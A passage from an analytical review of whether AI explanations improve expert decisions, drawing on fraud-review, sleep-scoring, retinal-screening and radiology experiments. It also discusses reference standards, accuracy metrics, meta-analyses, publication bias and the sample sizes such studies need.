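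That study compared the whole assistant with no assistant, so the benefit could have come from the written comments or simply from a warning that made the clinician look again. Giving some clinicians only the warning would have separated the two. Researchers have varied the explanation in other studies of professionals' own work, but they measured only the decisions, not what happened afterwards.

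### Two experiments on fraud

Checking online purchases for fraud resembles diagnosis in some ways. At one large online retailer, a model gives each purchase a risk score. Software approves the 82% of purchases with the lowest scores and rejects the 3% with the highest, and human analysts review most of the rest. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) had three of these analysts review real purchases in three stages. The analysts first saw only the details of each purchase, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation listing the six features that most influenced the score.

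Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts but made it more realistic:

- Fraud made up 15% of the purchases, its actual rate among those that analysts review, instead of 50%.
- Analysts could pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as they do at work.
- The main score was the share of possible revenue that the retailer lost through wrong decisions.
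- Two control conditions listed randomly chosen features or plainly irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

They also increased the number of purchases in each condition from 200 or 300 to 500.

| What the analysts saw | First experiment: accuracy | Second experiment: accuracy | Second: fraud caught | Second: revenue lost | Second: average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
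| Risk score as well | 51.0% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| Score and SHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| Score and random features | – | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
| Score and irrelevant features | – | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62 s |

In the second experiment, the score alone made analysts significantly faster and more accurate. None of the three real explanations significantly improved on it by any measure, and together they made analysts slower. Random features did about as well as real ones.

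The revenue measure works like the utilities in the biopsy example. Amarasinghe and colleagues estimated that approving a fraudulent purchase costs the retailer three times the purchase's value, while blocking an honest one costs 0.8 times its value, including the risk of losing the customer. Analysts who saw LIME's explanations had the highest accuracy in the table and also lost the most revenue, because they wrongly blocked few honest purchases but let more fraud through. The differences between LIME and the score alone could be due to chance, but a retailer that chose an explanation by accuracy would have picked the one with the largest estimated loss.

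The two experiments' findings on explanations differ less than the second paper suggests. Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain in accuracy from explanations over the score alone was not statistically significant, though Amarasinghe and colleagues say that the earlier study found a significant gain. Neither experiment, then, established that explanations help. The effect of the score did reverse, from lowering accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment to raising it by 6 in the second.

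The share of fraud among the cases can change a comparison even if nobody decides differently. In the first experiment, analysts caught 36% of the fraud and approved 84% of honest purchases without the model, compared with 27% and 90% when they had LIME. With equal numbers of each, they did better without the model. If 15% of the purchases had been fraudulent and the analysts had caught and approved the same shares, their accuracy would have been:

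purchase details only: (0.15 × 0.36) + (0.85 × 0.84) = 77%

score and LIME: (0.15 × 0.27) + (0.85 × 0.90) = 81%

The same calculation for the score alone gives 72%, still below the 77% without the score, so the share of fraud does not by itself explain why the score's effect reversed. Other features of the experiment also changed, and the analysts may have behaved differently because they expected less fraud.

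Both experiments used the same three analysts and introduced the explanations last. In the second experiment, SHAP came first among the explanations, and the controls, which showed random or irrelevant features, came last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by then, which would make the controls look faster by comparison. With the real explanations, the analysts said they were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% when they had only the score, but they did not pass significantly fewer purchases to a senior colleague.

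### Sleep recordings

Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, asked eight professional sleep scorers to mark the start of each arousal, a brief disruption of sleep, in overnight recordings of patients' brain waves, breathing and other signals. This is a routine part of a scorer's job. Physicians use the number of arousals per hour to diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during the night.

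An AI marked where arousals probably began. Its opaque form showed only these marks, while its transparent form also showed the AI's confidence over time, the threshold it used and the signals that had influenced it. The scorers used each form both from the start and to check recordings they had already scored by hand.

Kraft and colleagues measured agreement with the clinic's own annotations, which they had also used to train the AI. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a scorer's marks that are right) and recall (the share of true arousals that she marks):

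F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Form and use of AI | AI alone: F1 | Scorers with AI: F1 | Scorers' F1 divided by AI's | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, from the start | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 18 min |
| Transparent, from the start | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 36 min |
| Opaque, as a check | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 38 min |
| Transparent, as a check | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.90 | 66 min |

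Kraft and colleagues report that transparency improved performance by about 30% when scorers used the AI as a check. They base that figure on the ratios in the fourth column, which were 0.90 with transparency and 0.69 without it. The scorers' own F1 rose by about 13%, from 0.52 to 0.59. When scorers used the AI from the start, their F1 was lower with transparency, but the ratio was higher because the AI had done worse on that recording.

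Each of the four conditions used a recording from a different patient, and dividing by the AI's F1 is meant to adjust for differences between the recordings. But a scorer who ignored the AI would get a higher ratio on a recording that the AI scored badly. All eight scorers saw the same patient in each condition, so rotating the recordings between conditions would help separate the effect of transparency from the effect of the recording, but recruiting more scorers would not.

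Comparing each scorer's final count with her own first attempt avoids part of this problem. When the AI was used as a check, the average error in the number of arousals fell from 35 to 21 with the transparent AI and from 31 to 27 with the opaque one. This favours transparency, but neither form significantly improved the accuracy of the counts.

Scoring with transparent help took about twice as long, partly because the scorers were told to engage with the explanations. They sped up once they knew what the explanations looked like. They rated the transparent AI 9.0 out of 10 for usefulness and the opaque one 7.4.

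Six of the eight preferred to have the AI from the start, but their counts were closer to the clinic's when they scored by hand first. They undercounted by an average of 43% with opaque help from the start and by 14% with transparent help as a check. One scorer finished a recording in five minutes by looking only at the places the AI had marked. This worked well because the AI was accurate on that recording, but she could not have found any arousals it missed.

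### Explanations that change speed more than accuracy

An explanation that leaves accuracy unchanged could still be worth showing if it saves time. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists examined retinal photographs for damage caused by diabetes. The AI's predictions made them more accurate, and adding explanations had only a small further effect. But the ophthalmologists decided significantly faster with explanations than with predictions alone. For images with mild damage, their accuracy improved significantly only when the predictions came with explanations.

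The format of the explanation also matters for speed. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* describes a simulated diagnostic experiment in which 22 physicians used a conversational AI with four formats, including decision trees and highlighted text. The researchers detected no effect of format on accuracy. Decision trees took less mental effort, and they were also faster, but only at some levels of AI reliability. Physicians preferred and trusted highlighted text.

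Explanations slowed people down in the fraud and sleep studies, but these results make it risky to assume that they always do. A highlighted patch on a retina may show an ophthalmologist where to look, whereas a sleep scorer must interpret ten extra traces for a single event. *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines both efficiency and diagnostic accuracy in ophthalmologists' work, including treatment decisions. A hospital would need both measurements to know how many patients it can treat well in a day.

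### Who counts as correct

The measured benefit of AI to the sleep scorers depended on which reference standard Kraft and colleagues used. With AI as a check, the scorers' average F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.56 against the clinic's annotations. Against a consensus of human scorers, it was 0.57 both with and without AI. With AI, the scorers found more of the arousals in the consensus but also marked more that were not in it.

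Kraft and colleagues conclude that the AI drew scorers towards the habits of the clinic that had trained it. This could be useful to a hospital that wants everyone to score in the same way, but it isn't evidence that the new marks are more correct. The consensus was also biased, in favour of the scorers' unaided work, because it combined their own unaided marks with the clinic's. The scorers' agreement with one another was poor too, at 0.11 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Experts who had neither taken part in the study nor helped to train the AI could have supplied a fairer standard.

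Other standards also have weaknesses. A biopsy can show whether a mole is a melanoma, but doctors usually biopsy only moles that look suspicious. A set of biopsied moles therefore leaves out the melanomas that every doctor thought were harmless. A panel of experts can judge any case, but if the panel misses a tumour, a physician who finds it with the AI's help will be marked wrong.

Published answers, like those to the picture puzzles in the GPT-4 experiment, may rest on test results the participants never saw. A radiologist could then give the most reasonable diagnosis for the images she saw and still be wrong. The answers may also have been in the language model's training data, which would make its advice better than it would be for a new patient.

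Researchers can also judge diagnoses against the average opinion of several experts. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The radiologists estimated the probability of up to 15 findings for each X-ray, such as a collapsed lung or a broken rib. Five expert radiologists also estimated these probabilities, and Martin treated a finding as present if the experts' average was above 50%. The 227 radiologists agreed with this standard on 90.09% of findings without AI and 90.61% with it, a gain of about one finding for every 13 patients.

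Which diagnosis counts as correct can depend on how the five experts' opinions are combined. In an invented example, the experts put the probability of pneumonia at 40%, 40%, 45%, 90% and 95%. The average is 62%, so pneumonia counts as present, but if the median of 45% is used instead, it counts as absent. A radiologist who diagnoses pneumonia would therefore be marked right under the first rule and wrong under the second.

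Martin used several standards to check which radiologists gained most from AI. Among radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy equally well, those who were less accurate alone improved more. A difference of one standard deviation in unaided accuracy went with a difference in improvement of:

- 0.69 points with the experts' average
- 0.48 points with their median
- 0.75 points with a standard based on the other radiologists in the experiment

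The effect had the same direction each time, but its size varied by more than a quarter of a point, about half of the average gain from AI. The experiment tested predictions without explanations. Explanation effects of a point or two could be just as sensitive to the choice of standard, so a study that reports one should check that it holds when the experts' opinions are combined differently.

### Equal accuracy, different numbers of missed cancers

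Even with a perfect reference standard, one figure for accuracy can conceal a difference that matters to patients. Suppose that 1,000 patients come to a clinic and 10% have cancer, which is 100 patients. Physicians see the same AI predictions with one of three explanation designs, and get these invented results:

| Design | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
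|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 10 | 90 | 90% | 90% |
| B | 60 | 40 | 60 | 90% | 76.7% |
| C | 80 | 20 | 0 | 98% | 90% |

Physicians are equally accurate with designs A and B, making 100 mistakes with each. But with B they miss 30 more cancers and raise 30 fewer false alarms. Plain accuracy gives both kinds of mistake the same weight, although a missed cancer is usually far worse than an unnecessary test.

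Balanced accuracy separates A from B, but it gives A and C the same score. Physicians miss 10 more cancers with C and raise 90 fewer false alarms. At this prevalence, balanced accuracy therefore treats one missed cancer as equal to nine false alarms:

(share of healthy patients) / (share of patients with cancer) = 0.90 / 0.10 = 9

That might be a sensible weight for some diseases, but it comes from how common the disease is. If 1% of patients had cancer, the same formula would make a missed cancer equal to 99 false alarms, although the harm to each patient would be the same.

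Prevalence also affects what share of referrals are false alarms. With design A, physicians would refer 180 of the 1,000 patients, and half of those referred would have cancer. In a study where half of the patients had cancer, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 500 referrals, and 90% of those referred would have cancer. Researchers who looked only at the study could easily overlook how many healthy people would be waiting for a specialist in the clinic.

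### Conditions that a short study leaves out

Researchers often include many diseased cases because they would otherwise need far more images to measure sensitivity. In *Screening Diabetic Retinopathy Using an Automated Retinal Image Analysis System*, a randomized trial in Mexico, ophthalmologists each judged 15 images alone, 15 with an AI's answer and 15 with both the answer and an explanation. About half of the images came from patients who needed a referral. Each condition used different images, so memory could not favour the explanation, and the two kinds of AI help alternated at random, so practice could not favour it either. But because the images were selected at random, 52.5% of those in the answer condition came from patients who needed a referral, compared with 46.7% in the explanation condition. A comparison of plain accuracy would therefore partly reflect the mix of cases.

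An AI can also determine which cases a person sees. The fraud analysts mainly saw purchases the model was uncertain about, and a hospital could similarly let software clear the most obviously healthy scans. Physicians would then see a higher proportion of difficult cases, for which the AI's predictions would be least informative. An explanation that helped with ordinary scans might not help with these, so researchers should test it on the cases physicians would see.

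Time pressure could change how much of an explanation people read. Based on median times in the sleep study, a scorer using the AI from the start could finish two recordings with opaque help in the time it took to finish one with transparent help. If patients are waiting months for a diagnosis, a small gain in accuracy might not justify halving the number of recordings scored. A fairer test would give each group the same total time and count how many patients each group diagnosed correctly.

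People may also work more carefully when they know someone is studying them. A moderator watched the sleep scorers through a shared screen, so the scorers may have read explanations they would normally have skipped. A comparison group without explanations does not remove this problem, because being watched could increase the use of explanations only in the group that has them. Researchers could reduce the problem by running the study for several weeks and recording how often clinicians open the explanations after the novelty has gone.

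The fraud analysts may have learned to ignore explanations during one experiment, and several months of use could change behaviour much more. Half of the sleep scorers said they had learned something new from the explanations, and a physician who learns from an explanation could become better at diagnosing patients without AI. She could also lose skill if she relies on the system instead of looking for herself. A study that tests her only with AI help cannot detect either change.

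To measure how explanations affect physicians' unaided skill, researchers would test physicians without AI, randomly assign them to use AI predictions with or without explanations for six months, and then test them again without AI on new cases. If, to use invented numbers, unaided accuracy fell from 75% to 71% in the prediction-only group and from 75% to 74% in the explanation group, the explanations would have preserved 3 percentage points of unaided accuracy, even if both groups had been equally accurate while using the AI. A third group that worked without AI throughout would show how much of the decline came from using the AI and how much from a harder second test.

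## What pooled analyses show, and how large a study must be

Few experiments on explanations have had enough participants to measure an effect of a few percentage points. A meta-analysis combines many experiments into one estimate and gives the more precise ones more weight. Because the tasks and scores differ, researchers first convert each result to a standardized effect:

standardized effect = (average with explanation − average without it) / standard deviation of individual scores

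Suppose people score an average of 81% when they see an AI's predictions with explanations and 80% when they see the same predictions alone. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, this one-point difference is a standardized effect of 0.1. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### Explained advice against unexplained advice

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, pooled comparisons of AI advice with and without an explanation, which isolate the explanation's effect. They included only experiments that compared separate groups of people, used tasks with a fixed set of answers and reported average accuracy. Nine articles qualified, with 11 such comparisons in total. The tasks included predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, identifying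 dog breeds and judging the fat content of meals.

The pooled effect was 0.07, and its confidence interval included zero. The results varied more between experiments than chance would explain. Schemmer and colleagues therefore calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of another such experiment would probably lie, and found that it ran from −0.59 to 0.74. If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, this would range from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 7.

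Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, applied similar rules to a larger literature and found 27 articles that met them. His comparison of advice with and without explanations included 7,706 participants.

| Analysis | Comparisons | Pooled effect (95% interval) | Variation not due to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 11 | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 57% |
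| Haag, all studies | 68 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |
| Haag, without studies at high risk of bias | 59 | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) | 53% |

The two estimates are close, but they share some articles, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The larger estimate is only just statistically significant and may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for instance from poor randomization or from excluding participants afterwards. The effect was 0.28 in studies at high risk and 0.05 (interval −0.04 to 0.14) in those at low risk. Only four of his 33 studies were at high risk, but removing them made the overall effect non-significant.

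The interval around 0.09 may also be too narrow. Several of the 68 comparisons can come from one study and share its cases and its AI, so they contain less information than 68 separate experiments would.

The two analyses define explanations differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted a display of the AI's confidence as an explanation, while Haag allowed it in the group without explanations. If confidence scores help people, that benefit counts toward the effect of explanations in the first analysis but not in the second. Haag's approach is closer to the definition used here, since a confidence score does not convey why the AI made its prediction.

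AI help as a whole had a much larger effect. People given explained advice outperformed people without AI by 0.59 in the earlier analysis and 0.52 in the later one. Most of this benefit evidently comes from the prediction, although subtracting 0.09 from 0.52 would not give the prediction's exact effect because the two figures come from different sets of experiments.

### Larger collections, less direct comparisons

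The most widely known meta-analysis of people working with AI is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covers 106 experiments reported in 74 papers from January 2020 to June 2023. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, so they yielded 370 effect sizes. To be included, each paper had to report results for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together.

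On average, the human-AI pair did better than the person alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. Complementary performance was therefore not the usual result, though it did appear on average where people were better at the task than the AI.

Whether the AI gave an explanation had no significant relationship with either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may wish to shift their attention from explanations to other factors, such as how the person and the AI divide the work. That priority is reasonable, but the finding is weak evidence about the effect of explanations. It compares effect sizes with and without explanations across experiments that also differed in task, participants and AI. The variation from those differences could easily hide an effect of 0.1.

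The same team's newer analysis illustrates the problem. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents, with little human involvement, search for, select and read experiments on generative AI. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes. This time, explanations were associated with significantly larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002).

Since the baseline is a person without AI, those gains include the effect of AI assistance itself. The experiments whose AI gave explanations may have used a better AI or a task that was easier to help with. The team tested each factor separately, did not correct for the number of tests and describes the results as exploratory. The extraction may also contain errors. The team checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves, and a second AI model agreed with 83% of the full-text inclusion decisions.

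### Reviews of the medical studies

Both analyses that isolate the effect of explanations exclude experiments in which the same people worked with and without them. The melanoma, gestational-age, neurosurgeon and insulin studies all had that design, so none could contribute to the pooled estimates of 0.07 and 0.09.

Ud Din and colleagues judged their 51 studies of medical imaging too varied to pool, and rated only eight (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. They classed any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk, although a small sample makes a study imprecise rather than biased. The rating therefore mixes two faults, but either is a reason for caution.

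They describe diagnostic results for three of the eight studies, and explanations did not improve diagnosis in any of them. Two of these are the neurosurgeon study and the breast cancer study by Rezaeian and colleagues. In the third, 45 emergency physicians could use an AI with heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19 in their ordinary work. The AI was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses.

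Results were more often positive when researchers asked clinicians for their opinions. Of the 22 studies that measured whether clinicians found explanations useful in practice, 20 reported a positive result. For diagnostic decisions, the share was only about two thirds, even counting comparisons with no AI. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from the AI's errors, and two of those reported a positive result.

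Many medical studies collect only opinions. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that 23 of 82 user studies from across healthcare measured task performance, so almost three quarters cannot show whether anyone made better decisions. When selecting those studies, they excluded 84 healthcare papers that had no evaluation with users.

### What an average can hide

A pooled effect near zero can mean that explanations have no effect in any setting, or that they help in some settings and hurt in others. For example, an average of the results from the hotel-review and beer-review experiments would not match the result of either one.

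Whether explanations help may depend on whether people learn the right answers as they go. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reports a new analysis of the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. When participants received feedback on outcomes, explanations were associated with better performance than either the person or the AI achieved alone. Without feedback, they were associated with worse performance than the better of the two. Feedback could help people learn which explanations accompany wrong answers. The pattern is tentative because the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways. Confirming it would take an experiment that assigns feedback at random. The question matters in medicine because a radiologist may wait months to find out whether she was right, or may never find out.

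The type of explanation may also matter. Haag found effects of 0.11 for explanations that show which inputs mattered, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which show how the input would have to change to alter the prediction. He concludes that type makes no systematic difference, but the data are too imprecise to support that. The interval for similar examples runs from −0.14 to 0.27, so their effect could be a noticeable harm or a benefit more than twice the 0.11 found for showing which inputs mattered.

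Ud Din and colleagues favour example-based explanations, including counterfactuals. Their strongest evidence is an experiment in which 118 people preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of heatmap and trusted them more. But the participants were not experts, and trust and satisfaction predict performance poorly.

The AI's accuracy probably matters most, but Haag could not test this because most of the studies did not report the necessary measures or varied too little. A pooled accuracy score also does not separate decisions made after correct advice from those made after wrong advice, or missed cancers from false alarms. More studies of the same kind would make the average more precise but would not show any of this.

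### Selective publication

Meta-analyses can only pool results that researchers report. If experiments in which explanations don't improve decisions go unreported, the average benefit across the remaining experiments will be too high.

The usual check for selection of significant results compares small experiments with large ones. A small experiment reaches significance only if its estimated effect is large, so this selection leaves small experiments with larger effects than big ones. Egger's test measures this relationship. Vaccaro and colleagues found it, both in 2024 and in *AutoAnalysis*, when comparing people working with AI to people working alone, so claims that AI helps people may be somewhat inflated. They found no significant sign of it when comparing the human-AI pair with the better of the person and the AI.

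Haag found no sign of publication bias in comparisons of explained and unexplained advice either. This is mildly reassuring, and the bias may be weaker here because the failure of a popular method is also worth publishing. But Egger's test cannot detect whether a team measured accuracy, speed and trust and reported only whichever improved. Haag rated studies as low risk even if they had not published a plan in advance, so selective reporting could affect his low-risk group as well.

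### How many participants a study needs

Researchers choose the size of a study from the smallest effect they want to detect. They usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real and of that size. For a standardized effect d:

same people in both conditions: participants = (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

separate groups: participants per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

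The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second formula has an extra 2 because both groups' averages are uncertain.

In the eye-tracking melanoma study, the effect size was about 0.29, which is the dermatologists' average gain (2.8 points) divided by the standard deviation of their individual gains (nearly 10 points, inferred from the reported P-value).

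| Standardized effect | Participants, same people in both conditions | Participants in each of two separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 970 | 1,940 |
| 0.29 | 93 | 186 |
| 0.50 | 31 | 63 |
| 0.89 | 10 | 20 |

The two columns use different standard deviations. When the same people are tested in both conditions, d depends on how much their gains vary, but when separate groups are compared, it depends on how much people's scores vary. The figure of 186 assumes that the two standard deviations are equal. If dermatologists' scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, detecting the same 2.8-point gain would take about 290 people in each group.

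Even 93 dermatologists are probably too few for a new study. The gain of 2.8 points may be partly due to practice, and an effect that reached significance is more likely to be overestimated than underestimated. If the true effect were half as large, the study would need four times as many dermatologists, about 370.

Few medical studies come close to the size needed. Those reviewed by Ud Din and colleagues had a median of ten clinicians, and only one used a power calculation to choose its size. The table shows that a study of ten people can reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 or larger. An exact calculation, which allows for the extra uncertainty in small samples, raises this to about 1.0. Comparing the groups of 23 and 24 radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning or its standard output could reliably detect only a difference of about 10 percentage points or more.

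### Why more cases do not replace readers

When a team can recruit only ten clinicians, showing each of them more cases makes each clinician's result more precise, but it does not make the ten more representative of other clinicians. If an explanation helps some people more than others, the average benefit depends on who took part.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true effect varies between clinicians with a standard deviation of 6 points, and that chance adds a standard deviation of 40 points on a single case. The uncertainty in the average effect is then:

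standard error = √((6² + 40² / cases) / clinicians)

| Clinicians | Cases each | Standard error | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 3.7 points | 10.3 points |
| 10 | 64 | 2.5 points | 6.9 points |
| 10 | Unlimited | 1.9 points | 5.3 points |
| 40 | 16 | 1.8 points | 5.2 points |

Forty clinicians who judge 16 cases each give a more precise estimate than ten clinicians who judge 64 each, although both groups make 640 decisions. The estimate from the forty is even slightly more precise than one from ten clinicians with unlimited cases. Treating all 640 decisions as independent would hide this difference and make the smaller group's result look more certain than it is.

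Extra clinicians cannot replace cases either, because the formula leaves out how much the result would change with a different set of cases.

### What a non-significant result means

If explanations have a true effect of 0.29 and many teams each test them on ten clinicians, only about one team in seven will get a significant result. The other six may report that explanations made no difference, and a reviewer who counts positive and negative studies will conclude that explanations usually fail.

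With ten people, an estimated effect has to reach about 0.72 to be significant, so any significant estimate will be at least two and a half times the true effect. If journals prefer significant results, readers will mainly see these exaggerated estimates. The same small studies can therefore make explanations look useless in one review and highly effective in another.

A confidence interval is more informative than the label "not significant". In the 2024 melanoma study, the P-value of 0.34 implies an interval from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of nearly 3, which is reasonable evidence against a gain of 5 points but no evidence against a gain of 2.

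To claim that an explanation has no useful effect, researchers must decide beforehand on the smallest useful effect and then show that the true effect is smaller. If dermatologists' gains vary as they did in the eye-tracking study, a study would need about 200 dermatologists to show that an explanation changes accuracy by less than 2 points in either direction, even if its true effect were exactly zero.
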